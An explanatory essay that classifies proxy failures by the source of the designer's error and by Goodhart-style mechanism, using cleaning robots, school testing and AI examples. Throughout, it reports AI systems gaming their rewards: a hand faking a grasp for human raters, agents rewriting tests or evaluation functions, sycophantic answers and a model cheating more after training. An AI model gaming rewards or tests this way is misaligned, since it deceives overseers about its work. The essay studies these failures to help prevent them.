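# Classifying proxy failures by the source of the error and by the mechanism of divergence

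## What is a proxy failure, and what two questions can be asked about it?

A proxy failure happens when someone optimizes a measurable stand-in for a goal and gets less of the goal than the measure suggested, or harms it. Exam scores, for example, can rise while pupils learn no more than before. Such failures are common in machine learning because a programmer must give a learning system some number to maximize, and that number rarely covers everything the programmer wants. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) proposed the term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* as a common name for patterns that several disciplines had labeled separately. The best known label is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The new term was modeled on "market failure", because a failing proxy may still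 partly track the goal, just as a failing market still trades.

Researchers classify proxy failures in two ways. In machine learning, they usually classify them by the source of the error, meaning the part of the design where the gap between proxy and goal arose. The source can be what the system could observe, how the designer set up the reward, or what the environment let the system reach. The other classification, which grew out of Goodhart's law, is by the mechanism of divergence, meaning how optimization separates the proxy from the goal. Its four categories are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It is not obvious whether a failure's category in one scheme determines its category in the other.

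### A robot that sees no mess

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designer wants the office clean, but the robot has an imperfect view of the office, so the designer rewards it for not seeing any messes. The reward is a number that training pushes upward. This reward works at first, because sweeping up crumbs removes them from the camera image. But closing the robot's eyes also removes them from the image, so one movement gets the same reward as an hour of sweeping. If training finds that movement, the reward rises to its maximum while the office gets dirtier.

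The goal, G, is what the designer wants, here a clean office. The proxy, M, is the measurable quantity that stands in for it, here the absence of messes from the image. The optimizer is the process that pushes M up, here the training procedure and the robot it produces. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats G and M as functions that assign a number to every possible state of a system. The designer, whom the paper calls the regulator, knows too little to act on G and has to act on M. G and M rise and fall together in most states an office passes through in an ordinary week, but they stop doing so once the robot shuts its eyes, because the image then shows no messes whether or not the office is clean.

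Optimization pressure is how strongly the process favours high values of M. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the designer sets a threshold c and admits only states with M(s) ≥ c, so a higher threshold means more pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same idea as keeping the top fraction α of the options, ranked by proxy value, and letting α shrink towards zero. The effect on the goal depends on the error between proxy and goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, more pressure keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between M and G among the surviving options falls to zero and pressure becomes useless. In the worst case, the correlation turns negative, and the average value of G falls as the pressure rises.

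A proxy failure requires both a gap between the proxy and the goal and some optimization pressure. If a cleaning robot's training ends before it discovers that it can earn reward by closing its eyes, it will keep cleaning even though the reward is flawed.

Whether a proxy has failed depends on how much of the goal is lost. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example in which only happiness x and beauty y matter, and the true value of a state is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and someone maximizes happiness alone, the result is x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25.

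They have made things worse if they started from x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but slightly better if they started from x = y = 2, with a total of 4, though still far worse than possible. Neth therefore separates two losses, the shortfall from the best achievable state and the shortfall from the starting point. The definition at the head of this section uses a third comparison, between the outcome and what the proxy suggested. Starting from x = y = 2, measured happiness more than doubles while total value rises by about six per cent, which counts as a proxy failure even though nobody is worse off. The robot with its eyes shut may be a case of this kind, since the office need not be any dirtier than it would be without the robot, but it is much dirtier than the reward indicates.

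### Two questions about one failure

On Monday the designer finds a filthy office and a perfect reward record, and can ask two questions about what went wrong. The first is which part of the design created the gap between the reward and a clean office. Here it was observation, because the reward depended on what the robot saw, which can differ from the actual state of the office. A careful colleague could have found this flaw on paper before the robot ever moved. The second question is how optimization turned that gap into a loss. Here, training arrived at an action that changes what the robot sees without cleaning the floor. Nobody can tell this from the reward code alone, because the same reward might have led the robot to throw a sheet over the mess or to clean it up.

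A classification of failures is useful if it helps someone decide what to inspect or change. To answer the question about the source, the designer checks the camera and the reward code, and to answer the question about the mechanism, the training run and the actions available to the robot.

The two questions are easy to confuse. Amodei and colleagues sort safety problems by "where in the process things went wrong", which is a question about the source. But their list of ways that reward hacking (getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend) can arise includes both "partially observed goals", which names where the gap arose, and "Goodhart's law", which describes what happens to a correlation under pressure. The robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess illustrates the first heading. For the second, they imagine a robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses, and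 which pours the bleach down the drain. The robot with its eyes shut fits both headings, because seeing no mess also correlates with a clean office until training breaks the link.

Other work separates the two questions. John and colleagues first explain that proxies are imperfect because regulators cannot observe many goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence, and need a single ranking to choose. They explain separately that proxy and goal diverge when feedback rewards or selects by the proxy, in a system complex enough that some things affect the proxy without affecting the goal. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents that do research, places the proxy in the evaluator, the component that scores the work. It treats pressure separately, as how aggressively the system searches against that evaluator, so two systems can share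 an evaluator but differ in pressure. Computer engineers similarly distinguish faults from failures, as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues do in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault can remain in a program for years before some input causes a failure.

Proxy failures can also occur without a machine. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States where teachers and schools were under pressure to raise scores on a commercial multiple-choice test. The goal was achievement and the proxy was the score. In 1986, the last year of an older test, the median school's third-grade mathematics score was 4.25 in grade equivalents, a scale on which the national midpoint for that time of year was 3.7. The district then switched to a similar test and the median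 fell to 3.7, partly because the new test had tougher norms. By 1990 it had risen to about 4.3. When the researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, the median was 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 figure.

The recovery had been largely limited to one particular test. Low effort on a test that did not count is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers gave other pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, the scores came within about a month of the official ones. A change in the schools' intake is also unlikely, because minority enrolment had on average hardly moved. The evidence is strong for mathematics, but reading fits less well because scores on the new test never recovered. These were preliminary results for one grade in one district.

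Daniel Koretz, the study's lead author, has since given two diagnoses, which are compatible because they answer different questions. In an interview for Barker's *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?* (2019), he called the test "very small and incomplete" and predictable. In American Educator's *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability* (2017), he wrote that the chief problem "was never the tests themselves" but their misuse under high stakes. The gap lay in the test, which was short and predictable. The stakes then led teachers to shift time to tested material and coach pupils in test-specific tricks, and led some schools to remove weak pupils or cheat. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made the point about pressure in 1979, writing that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when scores become the goal of teaching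 (quoted in The New Republic).

### Selection and intervention

The four mechanism categories are based on a distinction between two ways of using a proxy. Selection means choosing among existing options by their proxy value. Intervention means acting on the world to change that value.

Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which introduced the four categories, uses basketball to illustrate the difference between selecting for a high proxy and causing the proxy to be high. Height correlates with skill at basketball. Someone who needs tall people will do well to pick skilled players, but someone who wants to become taller will not succeed by taking up basketball, because practice improves skill without affecting height. Garrabrant's test is that a failure is causal if it disappears when one samples a world in which the proxy happens to be high, without causing it to be high. Regressional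 and extremal failures still occur under such sampling because, as Manheim and Garrabrant explain, they require only selection. Adversarial failures involve another agent, who may select for a high proxy or cause it to be high.

In the office example, the designer is using selection if they let each of fifty finished robots clean for a week and keep the one that saw the fewest messes. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but the designer should expect a dirtier office than they would infer from the count, since the winner may have scored well partly because it had a quiet week. Closing the robot's eyes, by contrast, is an intervention on M.

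Training blurs this line because it selects among behaviours, some of which are interventions. *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction between a search that can try many options before it outputs one and a controller, such as a guided missile, that can take only one path through the world. Engineers often find good controllers by searching for them, and the essay tentatively suggests treating the two terms as kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Similarly, anyone classifying the robot's failure has to say whether they mean the training run that picked the behaviour or the behaviour itself.

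The distinction also limits what a correlation can prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in some reference data does not imply that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected goal value. A designer therefore has to validate a proxy under the selection and interventions it will guide. Many proxies will pass this test, and the paper notes that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the goal.

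### Three strengths of "orthogonal"

Two classifications are loosely called orthogonal when knowing a case's category in one does not determine its category in the other. People use the word for at least three claims of differing strength.

- (a) The two questions differ in meaning. "Where did the gap arise?" is not a rewording of "What did optimization do with it?"
- (b) Every combination of answers can occur. For each source and each mechanism, some possible failure has both.
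- (c) The answers are statistically independent in real cases. Among actual failures, the mix of mechanisms is the same whatever the source, so that P(source and mechanism) = P(source) × P(mechanism).

Two questions can differ in meaning even if some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, an engineer can ask whether a computer fault had a natural or a human cause, and whether anybody intended it, but no fault is both natural and intended. Every combination can also occur without the answers being independent. Both tall and short people can be good or bad at basketball, but a good player is much more likely than a bad one to be tall. Conversely, if the answers are independent and every category has some cases, then every combination has some cases, and if every combination can occur, the two questions must differ in meaning.

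Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Definitions are enough to show a difference in meaning, but showing that every combination can occur takes a convincing case of each, not just a filled-in table. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz tabulates mistakes in a causal model by which aspect of the model was wrong and why. All nine cells have an entry, but each entry only combines the descriptions of its row and column. Mateusz also concedes that one of the nine, in which an intervention breaks the causal structure itself, is "in a strict sense" impossible.

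Independence is the hardest to establish because it requires a sample of real failures that nobody picked for being striking. It also matters most to someone with a broken system. If every combination can occur but some are far more common than others, a designer who has found the source can still infer which mechanism is likely and check for it first.

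## Where can the designer's error lie?

The best-known list of what a designer can get wrong is still the one Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, which gives six ways reward hacking can arise. The office robot example has already illustrated two of them, partially observed goals (the closed eyes) and Goodhart's law (the bleach). The other four are complicated systems, abstract rewards, feedback loops and environmental embedding.

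### Six entries, two kinds of answer

Complicated systems are a source of error because a more complex agent, with more strategies open to it, is more likely to have one that corrupts its reward, just as a longer program is more likely to contain a bug. In the video game Super Mario, for example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game. Abstract rewards are a problem because some goals cannot be written as a formula, so the designer has to train a neural network to recognise them. Such networks give badly wrong answers on certain inputs. A learned reward with many input variables may be open to hacking if it is far too high along even one of them.

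Feedback loops occur when part of an objective reinforces itself. Suppose an ad system displays popular ads in larger type. Larger type attracts more clicks, so an ad that briefly becomes popular by chance can stay on top permanently. The designer meant clicks to measure usefulness, but they now largely reflect type size. Environmental embedding means that some physical device has to compute even the most abstract reward. An agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score, which researchers call wireheading. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

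Four of the six entries identify a place to look for the error: the robot's view, the surrounding software, the learned reward or the hardware that computes it. The other two, Goodhart's law and feedback loops (which Amodei and colleagues call a special case of Goodhart's law), describe the mechanism of divergence but not its source. A designer who learns that the correlation between clicks and usefulness has broken down still doesn't know whether to repair the reward, which counts clicks without correcting for type size, or the display rule that sets the type size.

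This does little harm to the paper's argument that wrong objectives have general causes and are more than lapses by individual designers. But it makes the list unsuitable as one axis of a table, because the same failure can appear in it twice. Later lists have the same problem. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six categories, including exploiting bugs in the environment, which is defined by where the error lies, and optimizing poorly correlated metrics, which is defined by how the proxy diverges from the objective.

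### Errors in building the task

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) focus more closely on the designer's work in *Specification gaming*, an article for the AI company DeepMind. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected about 60 examples. They blame a misspecified task in every case, but they use "task specification" broadly to cover the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment. The useful information is therefore in the separate causes they describe.

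The first is poor reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding a system for steps towards the goal, so that it doesn't have to find a complete solution by chance before it receives any reward. Their example is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's first-hand account, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), reports that the boat found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and timed its turns to hit them each time. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

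One form of shaping cannot produce such a loop, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates the result. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the payments along any path add up to φ(end) − φ(start), so a path that returns to its starting point earns nothing. Shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks. The boat earned points on every lap, so its reward did not have this form.

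The second cause is a final reward that leaves something out. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the block upside down. They point out that a fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

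The original reports of both cases complicate this division. OpenAI's researchers added no shaping reward to the boat race and used only the game's own score, which they assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), by contrast, reports that the Lego-stacking arm learned nothing when the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, so they added rewards for intermediate steps. In the version they describe, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. A grasp counted once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they took to be possible only if the arm was holding it. The arm flipped the brick because they had calculated a grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

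The example of bad shaping involved no added shaping, and the example of a bad final reward came from an intermediate reward, so each example would fit almost as well in the other's category. This suggests that shaping and final rewards are too similar to count as separate sources of error, especially since the fix in both cases is to rewrite the reward.

The third cause is error in human feedback. Instead of writing a reward, a designer can show people pairs of video clips, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a reward model on their answers. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot hand trained this way to grasp objects learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were holding the object. The team addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Krakovna and colleagues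 add that a reward model can also fail by generalizing poorly from sound feedback.

Fourth, the designer may make false assumptions about the simulator. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this software bug's exploitation to the designer's assumptions, many of which are never stated. The same kind of error can affect real systems. For example, someone who builds a system to manage traffic might wrongly assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

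The last cause, tampering, comes from one such assumption, that the system's actions cannot affect the task specification. This is true in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the specification is a computer file or a person's preference, and a capable system may be able to change either. A traffic system could earn high ratings by giving good directions, or by nudging its users to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

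### Sorting by repair and sorting by target

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them from the researchers involved, and divides reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the system earns it through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules. In the second, the environment is too loosely constrained, and the system gets round the challenge through a glitch or an omission. A flawed reward generally needs rewriting, while a loose environment needs bug fixes or explicit constraints.

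Two examples from the same StarCraft II benchmark, in which teams of agents fight small battles, show the difference between a flawed reward and a loose environment. In the first, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One race's shields regenerate, so the agents repeatedly let them recover and damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues count this as a flawed reward. In the second, which they count as a loose environment, agents left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints together specify the task.

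Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, describe four levels, mostly for language models:

- At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that raise its score, such as length or agreement with the user.
- At the representation level, it takes shortcuts that the score does not distinguish from real work, for example by guessing an answer and making up the reasoning.
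- At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of the reward model or of another AI model that acts as judge.
- At the environment level, it alters tests, logs or other equipment on which the evaluation depends.

The survey calls its four levels "mechanism classes" but sorts them by "locus of exploitation", meaning where the exploitation occurs. They are therefore closer to a list of sources, though the label might lead readers to mistake them for an alternative to the Goodhart mechanisms.

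The place a model exploits can differ from the place where the designer erred. A flattering answer exploits surface features of the text, but the designer's error was to train the reward model on ratings from people who tended to prefer agreement, and the designer has to go back to those ratings to fix it. Wang and colleagues split sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, across two levels. They place stock phrases of agreement at the feature level, and arguments built to support the user's view and leave out the counterevidence at the representation level. Both forms of sycophancy may come from the same ratings.

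The grasping hand shows how much the lists differ. Krakovna and colleagues put it under human feedback. Dharna and colleagues put it among flawed rewards and scores. Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, next to the rewriting of tests. All three choices are defensible because the hand used the camera angle to exploit the human judgement that served as its reward.

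### Three sources and a sorting rule

For the purpose of comparing sources with mechanisms, three rows are enough.

| Source of error | Where the gap lies | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation limits | The person or device giving the reward lacks a reliable view of what matters, or cannot afford to check it | Improve the view | The hand in front of the camera |
| Reward design | The information is available, but the formula or reward model ranks outcomes wrongly | Rewrite the reward or retrain the reward model | The flipped Lego block |
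| Environment access | The system can reach states or controls that the designer assumed were out of reach | Fix the bug or block the access | The walker sliding on hooked legs |

The rule is to sort each failure by the component whose repair would close the gap between proxy and goal. Dharna and colleagues already sort by repair, and this rule generalizes their practice and adds observation as a separate component. The grasping hand then belongs under observation limits, because the evaluators wanted the right thing and could have judged the grasp properly if they had been able to see depth.

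Observation is also limited by the time it takes. A designer might be able to judge an office's cleanliness perfectly by inspecting it for several hours, but nobody can do that after each of a million training steps. Amodei and colleagues discuss this problem under scalable oversight, separately from reward hacking, and note that designers fall back on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The row also includes cases where the evaluator sees too much. Dharna and colleagues report a case in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that overstated the skills needed for simple scripts, and the second copied these claims into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

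Most of the earlier entries fit into a row. Partially observed goals belong under observation limits, abstract rewards under reward design, and environmental embedding under environment access. Complicated systems can belong under reward design if the bug is in the reward code, or under environment access if it is elsewhere. Goodhart's law and feedback loops have no row of their own, so the designer has to classify each case by how it would be fixed. The bleach case, for example, falls under reward design if the robot has sensors that could detect a clean floor. The Fudan levels do not match the rows one to one. A reward model that overrates long answers needs retraining, whereas made-up reasoning earns full marks because of an observation limit, since the checker looks only at the final answer.

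The rule should count only practicable repairs, because otherwise the observation row would be empty. Amodei and colleagues point out that when an agent sees its task only in part, some reward function of its actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. In principle, a designer could therefore repair every failure of this kind by rewriting the reward. For the office robot, such a reward would use a belief state, a running estimate of how likely each condition of the office is, given everything the robot has seen and done so far. A robot that saw a spill and then shut its eyes would gain nothing, because the estimate would still include the spill. In practice, such rewards involve long and complicated dependencies and are often too hard to use, so a second camera on the ceiling is the more realistic repair.

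### When two repairs would work

The StarCraft agents that left their area of control are a hard case for the rule. When they left, the game's built-in program took over, and its victories counted as victories by the trained agents. The designers changed the boundary logic so that the program could no longer step in. They could instead have penalized the agents whenever it did, and Dharna and colleagues say they would then have filed the story under flawed rewards. Either change would fix the flaw, so the rule gives two answers, and nothing about the failure itself favours one of them.

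Some failures with two possible repairs still belong clearly in one category. The boat race belongs under reward design, even though the boat would probably not have gone round in circles if the track had no lagoon, as Dharna and colleagues remark. Treating the race as an environment failure and moving the targets would stop this loop, but the boat would still be rewarded for hitting targets and not for finishing, so it would circle again at the next cluster of reappearing targets. Rewarding net progress along the course would remove the incentive to circle anywhere.

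An older hardware experiment involves all three components. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz, and scored each candidate on its output over 2 milliseconds. One circuit with a nearly perfect score was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. An oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. A longer sample would have exposed the fluctuation, a different score would have given no credit for amplified noise, and shielding would have kept the signals out. Shielding looks like the weakest of these fixes, because the score would still have rewarded noise from other sources, but it is harder to choose between the other two.

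When a failure fits more than one category, Dharna and colleagues settle the tie by the repair that the team made. This gives most cases a single answer, but it makes the category depend on what happened after the failure. Two teams with the same bug could patch it differently and end up in different categories, and a failure that nobody has repaired would have no category. The rule also gives no single answer when a team makes two kinds of repair. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues put the case under the environment, but admit that it could easily have gone under rewards. It seems better to record both categories for a real tie, even though such a case then counts twice in any tally.

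### Failures with no faulty component

Some failures have no row because the reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. The agent earned reward only for visiting the right sphere next, but following the partner took it to the right spheres. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

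Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, although the feedback during training was correct. In their example, the training data didn't determine which of two goals the system should learn, because "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour in training. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier reported an agent that could still solve new game levels but didn't keep its goal of collecting coins.

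Such cases also fall outside the definition of a proxy failure. With the anti-expert, the proxy fell along with the goal. The reward turned negative as soon as the agent went wrong, so anybody watching it would have seen the problem. The usual remedy also leaves the three components unchanged. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, it went on collecting shields long after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps, some of which continued without monsters, solved this with the same reward.

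Wang and colleagues nonetheless list goal misgeneralization among the terms for reward hacking or closely related ideas. The two can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues discuss the language model InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If its training contained few harmful requests, it may have learned to be informative regardless of harm, which would be misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answers, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One InstructGPT author guessed that the ratings on such requests were noisy, so someone would have to look at the ratings to decide whether the case belongs in the table.

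The three rows apply even when the reward played no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models, with no training on the task, achieved high visible rewards in small test environments while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them. The visible reward had a gap, and the models were capable enough to exploit it immediately.

Conversely, training on correct labels can make a model more inclined to exploit gaps it meets later. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout prompted a model to cheat on programming tasks, kept only the answers in which it had not cheated, and trained models on those answers without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less, though still more than after training that kept the prompt. A likely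 explanation for the increase in cheating is that the reasoning in the training examples kept traces of the prompt. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. The authors agreed with a commenter that training on the answers alone would be a good check. With only 146 examples, a few mislabelled ones could have affected the results, but the authors searched by hand and removed the two or three they found.

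When such a model later writes code to satisfy a faulty test, the gap is in the test, and the sorting rule places it under reward design. The rule does not explain why this model exploits the gap when another would not. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes the opposite manipulation, in which researchers generate answers under prompts that discourage cheating and then train on them as if the prompts had allowed it. Models trained this way were less likely to learn to write special code for incorrect tests or to overwrite their own evaluation functions. The tests were not corrected, so another model could still exploit them.

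## How do proxy and goal come apart under optimization?

Garrabrant's 2017 taxonomy lists four ways optimization can turn a gap between proxy and goal into a loss. A basketball coach who can measure only height could run into all of them. The failure is regressional if the coach picks a random seven-footer, who will probably play worse than the best professionals, some of whom are much shorter. It is extremal if the coach seeks the tallest person possible, since Robert Wadlow, the tallest on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. It is causal if the coach gives the players high-heeled shoes, which make them taller but no better at basketball. It is adversarial if hopefuls learn how the coach chooses and lie about their height. In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant gave simple models of these types and divided all but the regressional type into subtypes.

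### Regressional: selecting for noise

The model here is M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal, and the noise is independent of G. An option with a very high proxy value probably has a high goal value, but it probably also has positive noise, which makes its goal value lower than the proxy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because no inexact measure can avoid it.

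*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the reward models that developers use to train language models, gives the size of the shortfall. If the goal and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

expected G = mean of G + (M − mean of M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Suppose the goal has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1. The fraction is then 4/5, so a proxy value 10 above its mean predicts a goal value 8 above its mean, and the other 2 are luck. A proxy value 20 above its mean predicts a goal value 16 above.

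Under these assumptions, the goal keeps rising however strong the selection, but by less than forecast. If the goal starts to fall while the proxy is still climbing, normally distributed noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Scaling Laws* applies this reasoning to its stand-in for true quality, which rose and then fell. Either the noise had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work, and the paper considers extremal failure mainly responsible.

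The shortfall is also predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, identifies it with the optimizer's curse. Estimates can be right on average over all options and still be too high for the chosen option, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. In principle, a Bayesian estimate removes this bias. It pulls each measurement towards typical values by an amount that depends on the noise, which in the example above means multiplying by 4/5. The forecast becomes unbiased but the choice stays the same, because the option with the highest proxy value still has the highest expected goal value.

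Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. In the essay's example, the goal has mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement is always off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal odds. An option that measures 11 must have a true value of 1 or 21, and one that measures −8 must have a true value of 2 or −18. Since 21 and −18 are practically impossible, the true values are almost certainly 1 and 2, which makes the option with the far lower score the better one. However, such calculations are often too hard to carry out, and they are only as reliable as the assumptions about which goals and errors are possible.

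### Extremal: leaving the range where the relation held

Extremal failures occur when selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. The first is model insufficiency, where someone has fitted too simple a measure to too few observations. Suppose the goal is x − x²/100, but the designer has only seen values of x between 0 and 5. In that range the curve is almost a straight line, so M = x looks like an excellent proxy, with an error of at most 0.25. But the goal peaks at 25 when x is 50 and falls back to zero when x is 100, while the proxy rises to 100.

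The second is a change of regime. Here the designer may have the relation exactly right for the region they have observed, but a different relation applies beyond some boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a,

where x and y are now two different constants. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed for which its makers designed it. Readings at the top of the scale then go with far more damage than the ordinary readings would lead anyone to expect. The boundary can also lie in the world and not in the instrument, since wind speed depends on height in one way in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it. A more flexible model might repair the first kind of extremal failure using the data already available. It cannot repair the second, because nothing inside the old region shows what happens outside it.

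A geometric example by Garrabrant shows how a real correlation can stop mattering. Let M and G be correlated normal variables, but suppose that only points inside the circle M² + G² ≤ n are possible. If someone samples a few points and keeps the one with the highest M, its G will tend to be high too. As the number of samples grows, the selected point approaches M = √n, where G has to be zero. At that stage, the circle's boundary determines the result and the correlation among ordinary points has no influence.

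*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise is already present when optimization is weak, so a small trial will reveal it, but an extremal failure may give no sign until optimization is strong. The line between the two is not always sharp. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* places it at the edge of normal experience and concedes that the errors on both sides are of the same type, separated by a "whopping quantitative distinction".

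*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) offers a numerical test for systems that learn by small steps. At each step, the test takes the cosine of the angle between the direction of change that raises the proxy fastest and the one that raises the goal fastest. A cosine of 1 means that all the effort that goes into raising the proxy also serves the goal. Anything below 1 is a regressional loss, and a cosine that stays below zero for a stretch of training marks an extremal failure, because each step then harms the goal.

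Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten data points from a noisy straight line. The proxy was accuracy on those ten points, and the goal was accuracy on new ones. For the first ten passes through the data, the angle was below 90 degrees and both kinds of accuracy improved. After that, the angle exceeded 90 degrees and accuracy on new points got worse. The test requires a way to measure the goal, so it is more useful in experiments than in deployment. The test also fits poorly with one of Fronsdal's examples, a camera that cannot register light above some maximum brightness. Above that maximum, the proxy changes only by random fluctuation, so further optimization should be useless but not harmful.

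### Causal: producing the proxy instead of finding it

In a causal failure, somebody intervenes, and the intervention changes the relation between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where the intervention can happen:

- **A shared cause.** Two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains this skill in everyone, scores on both tests may rise, but each test now predicts the other less well. The pupils may still be better off than before. The harm comes if the teacher goes on relying on the old correlation.
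- **An intermediary.** The goal affects something in between, which affects the metric. A warm room warms the air around a thermometer, which raises the reading. Someone who holds a lamp under the thermometer changes the middle link, and the reading no longer depends on the room.
- **The metric itself.** A teacher changes the grades, which has no effect on learning. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes also belongs here.

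A proxy and a goal can diverge under optimization even when the designer has made no mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one area slows the wind there, so acting on the model makes it incorrect.

Garrabrant's test for this type of failure uses the distinction between selection and intervention. The failure should disappear if one selects cases where the proxy is already high rather than intervening to raise it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Someone looking for rainy days can do well by picking days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain.

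Garrabrant's test also separates two failures that look alike. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the length of a language model's answers to illustrate both extremal and causal failure. In the extremal version, longer answers really are better up to some point, and a reward model trained on answers below that point keeps rewarding length beyond it. In the causal version, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. The paper says that selecting for length in this case does not improve quality. By Garrabrant's test, that claim is too strong, because picking the longest of a hundred naturally written answers would still tend to find an informative one, even though training a model to write longer answers would not make it more informative.

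*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that write software. Careful programmers tend to write both correct code and good tests, so tests are a sign of correctness. An agent told to add tests can write passing ones without working carefully, which leaves the code no better. The paper uses "regressional" more loosely, for any correlation that weakens under optimization, which would cover most extremal failures too.

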